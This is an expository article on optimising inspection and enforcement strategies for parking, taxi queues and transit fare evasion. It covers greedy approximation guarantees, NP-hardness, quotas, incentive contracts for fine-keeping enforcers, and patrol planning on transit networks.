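The result resembles one in auction theory by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, who showed that attracting one more bidder can be worth more to a seller than designing the best possible auction. Jalota and colleagues take their own guarantee as a reason to recruit another officer instead of spending computing effort on the best plan. At the taxi stands, a second inspector adds 38.5 hours to the greedy plan, while finding the best plan adds only 8.5 hours. Even so, the hiring advice is questionable because the inspector needs a salary and the calculation costs almost nothing.

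The guarantee is more useful as a limit on how much the greedy method can lose. The greedy plan falls short of the optimum by at most what one more inspector would add to the greedy plan.

### Getting closer to the optimum

An enforcer that wants a stronger guarantee can use a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which gets as close to the optimum as one likes in exchange for more computing time. In the scheme of Jalota and colleagues, one first chooses a number m. The scheme then tries every group of up to m locations that the budget can cover fully, each time with one further location covered partly, at many levels a small step δ apart. For each attempt, it spends the rest of the budget greedily on locations that it can bring fully to their thresholds. It then keeps the best plan from all the attempts.

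This plan achieves at least 1 − 1/(m + 1) of the optimum, which is half for m = 1 and 90 percent for m = 9. If the best plan fully covers no more than m locations, the computer tries exactly that group. If the best plan covers more, one of the attempts starts with its m most valuable locations. The greedy step can then lose at most the value of one other location in the best plan. Since the m starting locations are each worth at least as much as that one, the loss is at most 1/(m + 1) of the total.

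The scheme can exceed the inspection budget R by up to δ, because the best level for the partly covered location may lie between two steps and have to be rounded up. The guarantee therefore compares a plan that uses R + δ inspectors with the best plan for R.

The computing time grows very quickly with the accuracy. For L locations, it is roughly proportional to

m × L^(m + 2) / δ.

With 448 locations, a 90 percent guarantee and a δ of 0.1, this comes to about 10^31 steps, which no computer could finish.

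Jalota and colleagues leave open whether there is a fully polynomial scheme, whose computing time would also grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. *Approximation issues of fractional knapsack with penalties* (Kovalev, 2021) already gives one for knapsack items that can be split at a penalty, provided that taking more of an item never earns less. The compliance problem meets this condition because more inspection never reduces compliance, so the scheme applies.

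Kovalev's method rounds all values down to multiples of a small unit. It then goes through the items one at a time and records the smallest capacity that achieves each total value. For 448 locations and a 90 percent guarantee, his formula gives about 10 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. The method also stays within the original budget. Kovalev proves that without the condition on the values, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum, even for a single item, unless P = NP.

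### What a guarantee tells an enforcer

The guarantee of half the optimum holds for any combination of values and thresholds, so an enforcer doesn't have to check whether its locations are unusual. Half is the worst case, and most enforcers will do much better. An enforcer can use its own numbers to calculate how close its plan is guaranteed to be to the optimum, without knowing the optimum itself. At the taxi stands, the easier problem gives an upper limit of 123 hours saved, so the greedy plan's 106.5 hours is at least about 87 percent of the optimum.

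The greedy plan is also not guaranteed to improve on current practice. An enforcer whose roster already achieves 80 percent of the optimum could do worse by switching to it. The enforcer can avoid this by calculating what both plans would achieve and keeping the better one.

Both calculations depend on accurate thresholds. Suppose the true thresholds at stands B and C are 0.51 instead of 0.5. The plan that was optimal for 0.5 then inspects both stands slightly too little, and the hours it saves fall from 115 to 57.5. The greedy plan's savings fall only from 106.5 to 76.5, because stand A still complies. The enforcer should therefore add any safety margin to the thresholds before ranking the locations.

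Finally, the guarantees assume that inspecting one location is enough to deter the people there. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* considers people who can cheat through several channels and stop only if the auditor checks every profitable one often enough. The paper shows that the auditor can still find the best allocation exactly when checking only a few channels. With many channels, this becomes at least as hard as the densest k-subgraph problem, the problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links between them.

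Parking would have the same structure if each group of drivers could use either of two car parks and bought permits only if the enforcer inspected both. Each car park would be a point in the network, and each group of drivers would be a link between its two car parks. The enforcer could no longer rank the car parks one by one, because inspecting one of a group's car parks would not lead that group to buy permits unless the enforcer also inspected the other.

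## What if users differ, or inspections must be spread fairly?

The greedy method ranks locations easily when each location has a single threshold. But car parks mix cheap permits with expensive ones, and one visit checks them all. Many enforcers also have to divide inspectors among districts by quota, regardless of the ranking. With some changes, the greedy method keeps its guarantees when users differ. Quotas are harder to handle, and how much performance the method loses depends on whether the quotas overlap.

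### Two kinds of driver in one car park

Suppose 100 drivers in a car park need a permit that costs 4.50 dollars a day, and another 100 need one that costs 13.50 dollars. With a 45-dollar fine, their thresholds are 0.1 and 0.3. Up to an inspection probability of 0.1, none of the 200 drivers buys a permit, and an enforcer that keeps the fines earns as much as 0.1 × 45 × 200 = 900 dollars a day. Just above 0.1, the first group buys permits and the enforcer's income drops to 450 dollars. Income then rises at half the earlier rate, reaching 0.3 × 45 × 100 = 1,350 dollars at a probability of 0.3. Above 0.3, everyone buys a permit and there are no fines.

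More inspection can therefore reduce the income from fines without ending it. At inspection levels between 0.1 and 0.2, the enforcer earns less than it would at 0.1. It can stop at 0.1, the lower peak, or use three times as much inspection to earn one and a half times as much.

With one type per location, the enforcer only had to sort the car parks by size. Now it has to find the combination of peaks that best uses its budget. Jalota and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even with two types per location.

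Their proof again uses the partition problem, for example with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. For each number, one can design a car park with two types of driver that brings in these fines:

| Number | Lower threshold | Fines per day there | Higher threshold | Fines per day there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 16 | 0.30 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.40 | 24 |

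The enforcer has three-quarters of an inspector. Bringing all four car parks to their lower thresholds takes 0.5 and yields 64 fines. The other 0.25 can raise some of them to their higher thresholds. Each raise adds as many fines as the car park's number and uses one-fortieth of that number in inspection, so 0.25 adds at most 10 fines. Raising a car park only part of the way yields fewer fines for the same inspection. For instance, when inspection at the last car park goes just above 0.2, its fines fall from 16 to 12. The enforcer can therefore reach 74 fines only by fully raising car parks whose numbers add up to exactly 10, such as 2 and 8, and finding them would solve the partition problem.

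As with compliance, the problem is manageable if all thresholds are whole thousandths. The computer can fill in the same kind of table as before, but must compare every possible level of inspection at each location. For 448 locations and 30 inspectors, this takes about 13 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

### The concave upper curve

Greedy methods work well when the income curve at each location is concave, meaning that each further unit of inspection brings in no more than the one before it. The mixed car park's fine income is not concave, because it rises, falls and rises again as inspection increases.

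Jalota and colleagues replace the real curve with the lowest concave curve that never falls and never lies below it, like a string pulled tight over the peaks. In the mixed car park, the new curve rises in a straight line from zero to 900 dollars at 0.1 units of inspection, then in another to 1,350 dollars at 0.3. The slopes are 9,000 and 2,250 dollars per unit of inspection.

| Inspection probability | Real fine income | Concave upper curve |
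|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $450 | $450 |
| 0.10 | $900 | $900 |
| 0.11 | $495 | $922.50 |
| 0.20 | $900 | $1,125 |
| 0.30 | $1,350 | $1,350 |

With more types, some peaks may lie below the upper curve, and the method skips them. Jalota and colleagues give an example of a location with five types whose upper curve has only three segments.

The greedy method now funds segments instead of whole locations:

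1. Draw the upper curve for each location, going no further than the budget could reach there.
2. Put the segments from all locations in one list, steepest first.
3. Fund each segment in full, and stop at the first one that the remaining budget cannot cover.
4. Work out the most that the budget could earn at a single location, and keep the better of the two plans.

Slopes only fall along a concave curve, so a location's earlier segments always come before its later ones in the list.

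Suppose the enforcer also has car park B from the previous section, where 80 drivers have a threshold of 0.5 and each unit of inspection brings in $3,600. The list then starts with the mixed car park's first segment, followed by B and the mixed car park's second segment. With a budget of 0.65, the enforcer can cover the first two, which use 0.6 and bring in $2,700. The next segment needs 0.2, but only 0.05 is left. The method stops here because using the remaining 0.05 would take the mixed car park to 0.15 and reduce its income from $900 to $675.

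Stopping can also cost money. With a budget of 0.75, the method still earns 2,700 dollars and leaves 0.15 unused. Using that 0.15 at the mixed car park would raise the total to 2,925 dollars. The best plan puts 0.3 there and 0.45 at B, and earns 2,970 dollars. An enforcer can easily recover part of this loss by trying the leftover inspection at each location and keeping any improvement. This never makes the plan worse, so the guarantees still hold.

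### Why the guarantees survive

The proof of the half guarantee is the same as before, except that the concave upper curve replaces the straight line. The best plan for the upper curves funds the segments in order, the last one only partly.

The two curves have the same value at this plan's allocation for every location except the one with the partly funded segment. The greedy plan earns at least the total from those locations. The best single-location plan earns at least the upper curve's value at the remaining location, because that curve never exceeds the highest peak the budget can reach there.

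The extra-inspector guarantee survives too, because no segment is wider than 1 and one more inspector is therefore enough to finish the last one.

With a budget of 0.75, the upper curves show that the optimum is at most 2,700 + 0.15 × 2,250 = 3,037.50 dollars, so the greedy plan's 2,700 dollars is at least about 89 percent of the optimum.

The approximation scheme from the previous section applies here only if the number of user types is fixed, and it is even slower. With two types at each of 448 locations, achieving the 90 percent guarantee takes about 10^55 steps, up from about 10^31. Jalota and colleagues leave open whether such a scheme exists when the number of types can grow.

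### Permit sales instead of fines

The same method works for an enforcer that wants compliance, but it may lead to a different plan for the same car park. In the mixed car park, permit sales are zero below 0.1, 450 dollars a day from 0.1, and 1,800 dollars from 0.3. Raising inspection from zero to 0.1 yields 4,500 dollars per unit of inspection, while raising it from zero to 0.3 yields 6,000. The string therefore runs straight from zero to 1,800 dollars and passes above the first step. An enforcer that wants permit sales should plan as if everyone had a threshold of 0.3, while one that wants fines should aim for 0.1 first.

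The lower step still matters when the budget runs short. If only 0.15 is left for this car park, the enforcer can still sell 450 dollars' worth of the cheaper permits. More inspection never reduces compliance, so when the remaining budget is too small to cover a whole segment, the method can still use it there. Both guarantees hold here too, and Jalota and colleagues apply this version at Stanford.

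### Many types and unknown types

Suppose drivers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of falling into a few groups. At an inspection probability of σ, a share 1 − σ of drivers still skip the permit, so fine income is 45 × σ × (1 − σ) dollars per driver. This curve is concave and peaks at σ = 0.5. Up to the peak, the upper curve is therefore the same as the real one, and the greedy method loses nothing.

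With no separate segments to fund, the enforcer adds inspection in small steps, each where it brings in the most. For two such car parks with 100 and 50 drivers and a budget of 0.6, the enforcer inspects the larger one with a probability of about 0.37 and the smaller one with about 0.23, and collects $1,447.50 a day. Raising inspection at the larger car park to its peak before inspecting the smaller one would bring in $120 less.

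The guarantees from Jalota and colleagues cover such cases provided that the value at each location stays below some straight line that starts from its value without inspection. This rules out locations where the first small amount of inspection would have an unlimited return.

An enforcer that knows only the odds of each type can use the same method, but its uncertainty makes the problem harder. Suppose a car park has 100 identical drivers, whose threshold is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. As the inspection probability rises, the expected fine income climbs to 450 dollars, drops to 225 and then climbs to 675. This is the same pattern as in the mixed car park, with each amount halved. If the enforcer knew the type at each location, it could solve the problem by sorting the car parks by size. Otherwise, it faces the NP-hard problem even though the drivers in each car park are all alike.

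### What an even spread costs

Without quotas, the greedy method may send no inspectors to some places, which many enforcers can't accept. Jalota and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which may want to keep the number of water-plant inspections in each state and county within certain limits. Police forces often set quotas for each beat, the area that a patrol covers. In the model, a quota is a minimum or maximum for the sum of the inspection probabilities in a group of locations.

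How much a quota reduces the time saved depends on where it falls relative to the thresholds. The three taxi stands in the previous section, A, B and C, had thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and full compliance there saved 30, 60 and 55 hours of waiting a day. With one inspector, the best plan skipped A and saved 115 hours. If a rule requires an inspection probability of at least 0.1 at every stand, an enforcer who does only the minimum at A and inspects B at its threshold has 0.4 left for C, which is below C's threshold. This plan saves 85 hours in total. The enforcer can save 106.5 hours by exceeding the minimum at A and inspecting it at its threshold of 0.2.

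Equal shares would be much worse. A probability of one-third at each stand is above the threshold for A but below it for B and C, and it saves only 68 hours. If these were car parks with the same values and thresholds, inspections below the threshold would not lead anyone to buy a permit, and equal shares would achieve 30 out of a possible 115. A rule meant to treat districts fairly can thus send officers to places where their inspections have no effect.

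### When ceilings overlap

The simplest way to respect ceilings is to fund segments in order of slope and give no location more than its ceilings allow. An example adapted from Jalota and colleagues shows how badly this method can perform. Ten districts each have their own taxi stand and share a central one. Every stand has a threshold of 0.5. Full compliance is worth 10 at each district's own stand and 11 at the central one. The enforcer has five inspectors, but in each district, the district's own stand and the central one may together receive at most 0.5 inspectors.

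The greedy method covers the central stand first because it is worth slightly more. That uses up all ten ceilings, so the other stands get no inspections and the total is 11. The best plan leaves out the central stand and covers the other ten, for a total of 100. With more districts, the greedy method's total shrinks towards zero as a share of the best plan's total. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't help, since the greedy method already leaves four and a half of its five inspectors idle.

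### Nested quotas

The problem arises because the central stand belongs to ten groups that have no other location in common. Quotas are nested, or hierarchical, if any two groups either share no locations or one contains the other. Counties and states are nested because each county belongs to exactly one state.

For nested ceilings, Jalota and colleagues use a two-stage method. The enforcer first allocates inspections to segments in order of slope, without exceeding any ceiling. This determines how much inspection each of the smallest groups gets. The enforcer then runs the ordinary greedy method within each of those groups, including the comparison with a single location.

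Nesting ensures that the first stage finds the best plan for the upper curves. If another plan were better, shifting a little inspection between two groups would bring it closer to the greedy plan without breaking a ceiling or losing value. Any loss must therefore come from locations that the real plan covers only partly. Quotas can raise the number of such locations from at most one to several.

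Jalota and colleagues give an example with five locations, a budget of 0.3 and one ceiling, which limits locations 1 and 2 to a combined 0.2. As at the taxi stands, partial coverage has some value.

| Location | Value | Threshold | Value per unit | Greedy plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.099 | 0.11 | 9.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.101 | 9.89 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
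| 4 | 0.87 | 0.089 | 9.78 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | | | | 1.21 | 2.97 |

The ceiling leaves location 2 just short of its threshold, and the budget leaves location 3 just short of its own. The greedy plan achieves only 41 percent of the optimum, so the guarantee of at least half fails.

This result depends on treating each of the three locations without a ceiling as its own group. If the enforcer instead puts them in one group, which takes no extra resources, the second stage has 0.1 to share among them and can cover location 4 fully. The total then rises to 1.99, or 67 percent of the optimum.

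### What extra inspectors buy back

Extra staff can restore the guarantees for nested ceilings if the enforcer also raises some ceilings to make room for them. The greedy method does at least as well as the best plan under the original staff and ceilings if each of the smallest groups gets one more inspector, and at least half as well if each group at the next level up gets one instead.

For water plants, one more inspector per state would secure half of the optimum, and at most one county in each state would need a higher ceiling. Matching the optimum would take one more inspector per county, or more than 3,000 across the United States. The number actually needed may be much smaller, because each group needs only a fraction of an inspector equal to the largest threshold. If no plant had a threshold above 0.05, about 150 inspectors would be enough for 3,000 counties. In a city divided into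 police beats, the next level up is the city itself, so one extra officer secures half of the optimum.

These guarantees compare a plan that exceeds the original ceilings with one that stays within them, so they are of little use to an enforcer that cannot raise its ceilings.

The greedy method first meets the floors, starting with the smallest groups, and then spends the rest of the budget in order of slope. Jalota and colleagues prove that if each of the smallest groups must receive at least two inspectors, this method achieves half of the optimum without extra staff or higher ceilings. These floors help because, with that much inspection in a group, the locations the method funds in full are worth at least as much as the one it leaves unfinished.

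### When offenders choose the place

In security games with one attacker, restrictions on where guards can go are the main source of difficulty. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proves that finding the defender's best commitment is essentially as hard as finding the most valuable allocation the restrictions allow. This is easy if the only restriction is the number of guards. The enforcement problem is hard even then, because users switch abruptly between paying and not paying.

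Adding attacker types makes security games much harder to solve. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) models a catcher who spreads resources over several sites and evaders who each choose where to go. The evaders can represent the types of attacker an airport might face. The model also describes an examiner who draws questions from a known list while students decide which answers to memorise.

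With one type of attacker who strikes one target, the best commitment is easy to find. For each target, the defender solves a linear program for the best plan that would lead the attacker to choose it, and picks the best of these plans. Li and colleagues prove that with several types, the problem is strongly NP-hard, even if each type strikes only one target. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small, so a table like the one for parking cannot solve it quickly unless P = NP.

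The proof turns a logic puzzle into a security game. Each statement in the puzzle has two targets, one for true and one for false, and guarding a target rules that possibility out. Some attacker types compare the two targets for one statement, while others compare all the targets that appear in one of the puzzle's conditions. The defender does as well as possible only if the guarded targets give a solution to the whole puzzle. In the parking model, by contrast, each driver looks at only one car park, so the enforcer can work out the value of inspecting it without knowing what happens elsewhere. The table and the greedy guarantees both depend on this.

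Li and colleagues therefore offer an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium instead. It starts with no guards and adds coverage gradually, moving attackers between equally attractive targets so that at every step nobody wants to change. They could prove only an exponential upper bound on the number of steps, but in tests on random games with equal numbers of attackers and targets, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game.

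A Nash equilibrium is generally not the best plan to announce in these games. The model also assumes that the inspector gains from catching someone, which isn't true of a parking enforcer who doesn't keep the fines. In the first car park, such an enforcer earned nothing in the Nash equilibrium.

Jalota and colleagues present their work as the first to combine several inspectors, several user types and fast methods with proven guarantees. They say Li and colleagues only tested their algorithm in experiments, but Li and colleagues also proved that it finds an equilibrium, though not that it always does so quickly. The models differ too, since Li and colleagues let evaders choose among all the sites, while Jalota and colleagues fix each user to one location.

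## What happens if the enforcer profits from fines?

An enforcer that depends on fines needs people to keep breaking the rule. It therefore stops adding inspections at the threshold where they would deter violations, however much those violations harm other people.

In the earlier taxi-stand example, 100 passengers a day could each gain 9 dollars' worth of time by jumping the queue, and a 45-dollar fine puts the threshold at one-sixth. If the harm to everyone else is twice what the jumpers gain, it comes to 1,800 dollars a day. At the threshold, an enforcer that keeps the fines collects 750 dollars a day, while its officers' presence prevents one-sixth of the harm, worth 300 dollars. Slightly more inspection would deter all the jumpers and prevent the full 1,800 dollars of harm, but the enforcer would have no fines to collect.

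The same motive affects where officers go. Jalota and colleagues give the example of police who set speed traps where drivers are likely to speed, even though other roads have more accidents.

### Paying for compliance

To narrow this gap, Jalota and colleagues add a third player, the principal. This could be a government whose police department keeps the fines it collects. The principal offers a contract that pays the enforcer a share α of the compliance value, where α lies between 0 and 1. The enforcer then chooses its inspections to

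maximise fine income + α × compliance value,

and the principal keeps (1 − α) × compliance value. At the taxi stand, the daily amounts in dollars are:

| Share α | Enforcer's income if jumping continues | Enforcer's income if jumping stops | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.25 | 825 | 450 | 225 |
| 0.40 | 870 | 720 | 180 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 975 | 1,350 | 450 |

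At a share of 0.5, the enforcer is indifferent, and it switches because Jalota and colleagues assume it breaks ties in the principal's favour. A smaller share leaves the principal worse off than no share, because the enforcer is paid but doesn't switch. At 0.4, the principal pays 120 dollars for the 300 dollars of compliance value it was already getting.

The switching point follows from setting the two incomes equal:

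α × p = threshold × (k × Λ + α × p), which gives α = Λ × d / p.

The share must therefore be at least the violators' total gain divided by the value of stopping them, which here is 900/1,800, or one half. This minimum does not depend on the size of the fine, and the same formula applies to car parks.

For permit sales, the value of stopping violations is the permit income, which equals what the drivers gain by not paying. So α would have to be 1, meaning the principal would have to give all the permit income to an enforcer that keeps the fines. The principal would do much better to send the fines elsewhere, as Stanford's arrangement already does. The enforcer would then maximise only its payment under the contract, and any share above zero would give it the principal's priorities.

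A contract also requires the principal to pay the enforcer for the violations it prevents, so someone has to estimate how many people would have jumped the queue without the officers. The enforcer gains if that estimate is too high.

### How the enforcer responds to a contract

With many locations, finding the enforcer's best plan under a contract is NP-hard in general. Jalota and colleagues adapt the greedy method by calculating two returns per unit of inspection at each location:

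- k × Λ + α × p if violations continue;
- α × p / threshold if they stop.

The enforcer ranks locations by the larger of the two and allocates inspections to them in that order, up to their thresholds. As before, it compares the result with the best plan for a single location. At the taxi stand, a share of 0.4 returns $5,220 if the enforcer lets the jumping continue and $4,320 if it stops it, so it lets the jumping continue. At a share of 0.6, the returns are $5,580 and $6,480, so it stops the jumping.

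The half guarantee and the extra-inspector guarantee still hold, but they now apply to the enforcer's combined income. A plan could earn most of that income from fines and still produce little compliance.

A larger share never reduces compliance if the enforcer always chooses its best plan. Take two shares, α₁ and a larger one, α₂. Let Q₁ and P₁ be the fine income and compliance value of the best plan under the first share, and Q₂ and P₂ those under the second. Each plan is the best under its own share, so

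Q₁ + α₁P₁ ≥ Q₂ + α₁P₂ and Q₂ + α₂P₂ ≥ Q₁ + α₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the fines and leaves (α₂ − α₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0. Since α₂ is larger than α₁, P₂ is at least as large as P₁.

Jalota and colleagues prove the same result for the greedy method only if the locations with the most at stake also offer the most compliance value per unit of inspection. This condition holds, for example, if users gain the same amount everywhere.

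### How the principal chooses the share

The principal wants the share that leaves it with the most. Compliance changes abruptly as locations switch, so the principal cannot find this share by following a smooth curve to its peak. Jalota and colleagues instead try shares from 0 to 1 in regular steps, such as 0.05, and keep the best.

This grid search provably comes close to the optimum. If the ideal share lies between two steps, rounding it up to the next one cannot reduce compliance, so the principal loses only the extra payment, which is at most one step times the compliance value. With steps of 0.05, the loss is at most 5 percent of the highest compliance value the inspectors can achieve.

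At the taxi stand, a grid with steps of 0.2 does not include the ideal share of 0.5, so the principal chooses 0.6 and keeps 720 dollars instead of 900.

### The Mumbai simulation

Jalota and colleagues tested contracts in a simulation of 448 share-taxi and auto-rickshaw stands in Mumbai. They had observed one stand, where about 125 passengers arrived in an hour. They treated the men, about 80 of the passengers, as the potential queue-jumpers because boarding a moving vehicle ahead of the queue is harder for many women.

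For each of the 448 stands, they drew the number of potential jumpers from an exponential distribution with an average of 80, which produces many small stands and a few very large ones. They drew each stand's gain from jumping in the same way, with an average of 20 rupees. They varied the number of inspectors from 1 to 30 and the fine from 50 to 500 rupees.

They set the value of stopping the jumpers at Λ × d^x, with x between 1 and 2. If x is 1, the harm to others equals the jumpers' gain. If x is 1.25, a passenger who gains 20 rupees costs the others about 42 rupees.

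With x at 1.25 and a fine of 500 rupees, an enforcer that cared only about fines achieved about 8 percent of the compliance value that the greedy method achieved when used to target compliance. A contract that paid the enforcer half of the compliance value it achieved (α = 0.5) raised this to about 86 percent. After paying the enforcer, the principal kept about 43 percent, five times what it had without a contract, and no other share tested left it better off. These percentages hardly changed with the number of inspectors.

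With x at 1, the enforcer did not change its plan until α reached 1, which leaves the principal nothing. The switching formula explains both results. The required share is 1 at every stand when x is 1, and about 0.47 at a stand where jumpers gain 20 rupees when x is 1.25, just below the share that worked.

The 86 percent therefore depends heavily on an assumed value of harm. It also depends on the currency unit, because raising an amount of money to the power 1.25 gives a different answer in rupees than in paise (hundredths of a rupee). In paise, the same stand would need a share of only about 15 percent. Jalota and colleagues call their inputs a starting point and say data from each stand would give more accurate results. The simulation supports contracts where the harm from violations is much greater than the violators' gain, but it doesn't show what share Mumbai should pay.

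### Can higher fines replace inspectors?

A higher fine lowers every threshold. With the gains assumed for Mumbai, bringing all 448 stands to their thresholds would take about 108 inspectors at a fine of 50 rupees, but only about 17 at 500.

The same logic applies to tax audits in *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), where a firm caught evading pays a fixed multiple of the tax it evaded. If the multiple is 4, a firm gains nothing on average by evading once the audit probability reaches one in four, however much it hides. Doubling the multiple halves the audits needed. Under the best policy, the auditor checks each profit report either with exactly the probability needed to deter evasion or not at all, like the all-or-nothing inspections at car parks.

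Once fines are very large, raising them further matters less than catching people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a company that can save 100 million rupees a year by neglecting data protection, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees, the legal maximum, and 1 billion in lost reputation. Complying is cheaper if the chance that a breach happens and is penalized is above 2.9 percent. Apart from the maximum fine, the figures are invented, but the example shows why a regulator that can impose large fines may still need more investigators.

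Parking fines face tighter limits. The law may cap them, and the public may not accept a fine far above the price of a permit. A very high fine also punishes people who forgot to renew a permit, and it cannot deter them.

If the enforcer keeps the fines, raising them can also lead to more harm. At the taxi stand, raising the fine from 45 to 450 dollars lowers the threshold to about 0.02. The enforcer's income rises from 750 to 882 dollars a day, but officers are there so rarely that the harm they prevent falls from 300 dollars' worth to 35.

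The same effect appears across many stands in the Mumbai simulation. With 15 inspectors and x at 1.25, a fine-seeking enforcer achieved about 44 percent of the greedy method's compliance value at a fine of 50 rupees and 8.4 percent at 500. Part of this drop occurs because higher fines help an enforcer that wants compliance. But the fine-seeking enforcer also prevented less harm than it did at the lower fine, because it moved inspectors from crowded stands to smaller ones where less was at stake.

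Contracts also recovered more of the compliance value when fines were lower. Jalota and colleagues see this as an argument for low to moderate fines where the enforcer seeks revenue. A city that wants to use higher fines to save on inspectors should first change who keeps the fines.

### When officers have to search

On city streets, officers have to find illegally parked cars one at a time, and they miss some. In *Parking Enforcement*, Nourinejad and Roorda reject the standard inspection game for this reason. In that game, the number of officers has no effect, and a car that stays all day is no more likely to get a ticket than one that stays five minutes. The game also omits the nonlinear relationship between the number of tickets and the numbers of officers and illegally parked cars.

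They replace it with a search model like those economists use for workers and employers looking for each other. In one version, the number of tickets per hour is proportional to

(illegally parked cars)^a × (officers)^b,

where a and b are between 0 and 1 and rise with better detection technology. Suppose both are 0.5, there are four officers, and each car stays an hour. With 100 illegally parked cars, officers write 20 tickets an hour, so each driver has a 20 percent chance of getting one. With 400 cars, they write 40 tickets, and the chance falls to 10 percent. Drivers weigh this risk when they choose whether to park illegally and for how long.

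Nourinejad and Roorda then choose the fine and the number of officers together. They find that an enforcer that wants profit does best with a high fine and very few officers. At the most profitable fine, an extra officer brings in no extra money, because his tickets only replace those lost as drivers start to park legally or leave sooner. The enforcer can therefore save that officer's wages. They say that in practice the enforcer has to set the highest fine that society accepts and then choose the number of officers.

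In Nourinejad and Roorda's numerical example, society also does best with high fines and few officers, but with enough enforcement that nobody parks illegally. Better-informed drivers reduce the enforcer's profit, which gives an enforcer that wants profit a reason to keep its plans vague. They also increase social welfare, so Nourinejad and Roorda advise cities that want less illegal parking to publish their enforcement plans.

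One surprising result from Nourinejad and Roorda is that a higher fine leads to more illegal parking if drivers are perfectly informed. Legal and illegal parking must be equally attractive in this equilibrium, so a higher fine must be offset by a lower chance of a ticket, which requires more illegally parked cars. But the equilibrium is unstable, because if a few drivers switch to legal parking, the others face a higher chance of a ticket and have reason to switch too. Nourinejad and Roorda expect the result to matter only at mass events, where drivers park illegally because they think everyone else will.

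*Parking enforcement policies for commercial vehicles* (Nourinejad and Roorda, 2017) uses 1,940 observed stops by delivery vehicles in central Toronto to estimate how long deliveries take. In its model, drivers park illegally for short stops and legally for long ones. It assumes that an officer costs 15 Canadian dollars an hour and that each illegally parked vehicle costs other traffic 250 dollars an hour.

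The fine that minimised the total cost to society was 500 dollars with poor detection technology, 250 with better technology and 160 with the best. The highest possible profit stayed at about 800 dollars an hour in all three cases, because drivers parked illegally less often as detection improved. Toronto raised its peak-period fine from 60 to 150 dollars in 2015 and added officers.

In the Toronto model, each driver's risk rises with the number of illegally parked vehicles, whereas it falls in the other model. Officers with limited time are more likely to behave as in the other model, so the Toronto fines are a weak basis for setting real ones. They still show how better detection can replace a high fine.

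### When punishment has a cost

In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), harsher punishment also hurts the defender, so the highest fine allowed is no longer always the best. The defender can audit one of several targets and sets a punishment rate x between 0 and 1. An attacker caught by the audit loses x. The defender loses a × x, where a is a constant, whether or not the audit catches anyone, for example because harsh penalties create a climate of fear.

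If a higher fine also costs the owner more, the owner of a car park with 9-dollar permits will set a moderate fine. Suppose a full-time officer costs 225 dollars a day, and each dollar added to the fine costs the owner 1 dollar a day in complaints and lost goodwill. Drivers will buy permits only if the inspection probability times the fine is at least 9 dollars.

| Fine | Inspection probability needed | Officer's cost per day | Cost of the fine per day | Total |
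|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50 | 0.4 | $90.00 | $22.50 | $112.50 |
| $45.00 | 0.2 | $45.00 | $45.00 | $90.00 |
| $90.00 | 0.1 | $22.50 | $90.00 | $112.50 |

The best fine is 45 dollars. If officers were four times as expensive, it would double to 90.

Choosing the punishment also makes the defender's problem harder to solve. An attacker's expected penalty is the audit probability times the punishment, and a linear program cannot include the product of two unknowns. The problem is linear if the punishment is fixed, so the defender can solve it for many closely spaced punishment levels and keep the best result, much as the principal does with its contract.

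*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. Both versions use a single punishment rate for all targets, although an enforcer might prefer a higher fine where inspections are expensive. Jalota and colleagues say their methods also work when fines differ between locations. They leave open what happens when each officer tries to maximize the fines he collects himself.

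## What changes when inspectors have to travel through a network?

Ticket inspectors on a railway have less freedom than an officer who checks separate car parks and can pick one at random every morning. They cannot board the 8:05 train while they are still on the 8:00, and they can reach the far end of the line only when a train goes there. An enforcer that chose an inspection probability for each train separately could therefore produce a plan that no patrol can carry out.

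Users also have more options. A passenger can take another route or buy a ticket for only part of the trip, and a driver can pay for one hour and stay for two.

### Patrols as a flow

*TRUSTS*, by Yin, Jiang and colleagues, plans ticket checks for the Los Angeles Metro, which had no ticket gates at the time. About 300,000 people rode it every day, and consultants had estimated that it lost 5.6 million dollars a year to fare evasion.

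The users here are riders, and a rider's type is the trip, defined by where and when the rider gets on and off. The Blue Line, with 22 stops and 287 trains a day, has 46,630 types. Riders know the inspection probabilities. Their route and train are fixed, so they choose only whether to buy a ticket.

Yin and colleagues represent patrols with a graph in which each point is a station at a particular time. Links lead to the points officers can reach next, either by riding a train to the next stop or by staying at the station until another train comes. A patrol is a path through this graph. There are trillions of possible patrols, too many for a computer to compare one by one.

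The computer can work with the links instead. Let x be the average number of patrols on a link, which for a single patrol unit is the probability that the unit is there. The total x on the links into each point must equal the total on the links out of it. Let f be the share of passengers on the link whom a patrol would check. If officers check 10 passengers a minute, a three-minute ride on a train with 200 passengers gives f = 0.15. Officers don't check the same passengers again on the next link, so the shares add up over a trip. If a rider travels along two such links, each with x = 0.05 for a single patrol unit, the chance of a check is 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.015. With a 100-dollar fine, the expected fine is 1.50 dollars, the same as the fare.

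The enforcer then solves a linear program:

maximise the sum of n × u over all types,

where n is the number of riders of a type and u is what each of them pays on average. The constraints are:

- u is at most the fare;
- u is at most the fine times the sum of x × f over the links of the trip;
- as much flow leaves each point in the graph as enters it;
- the number of patrols and their total hours stay within what the units can supply.

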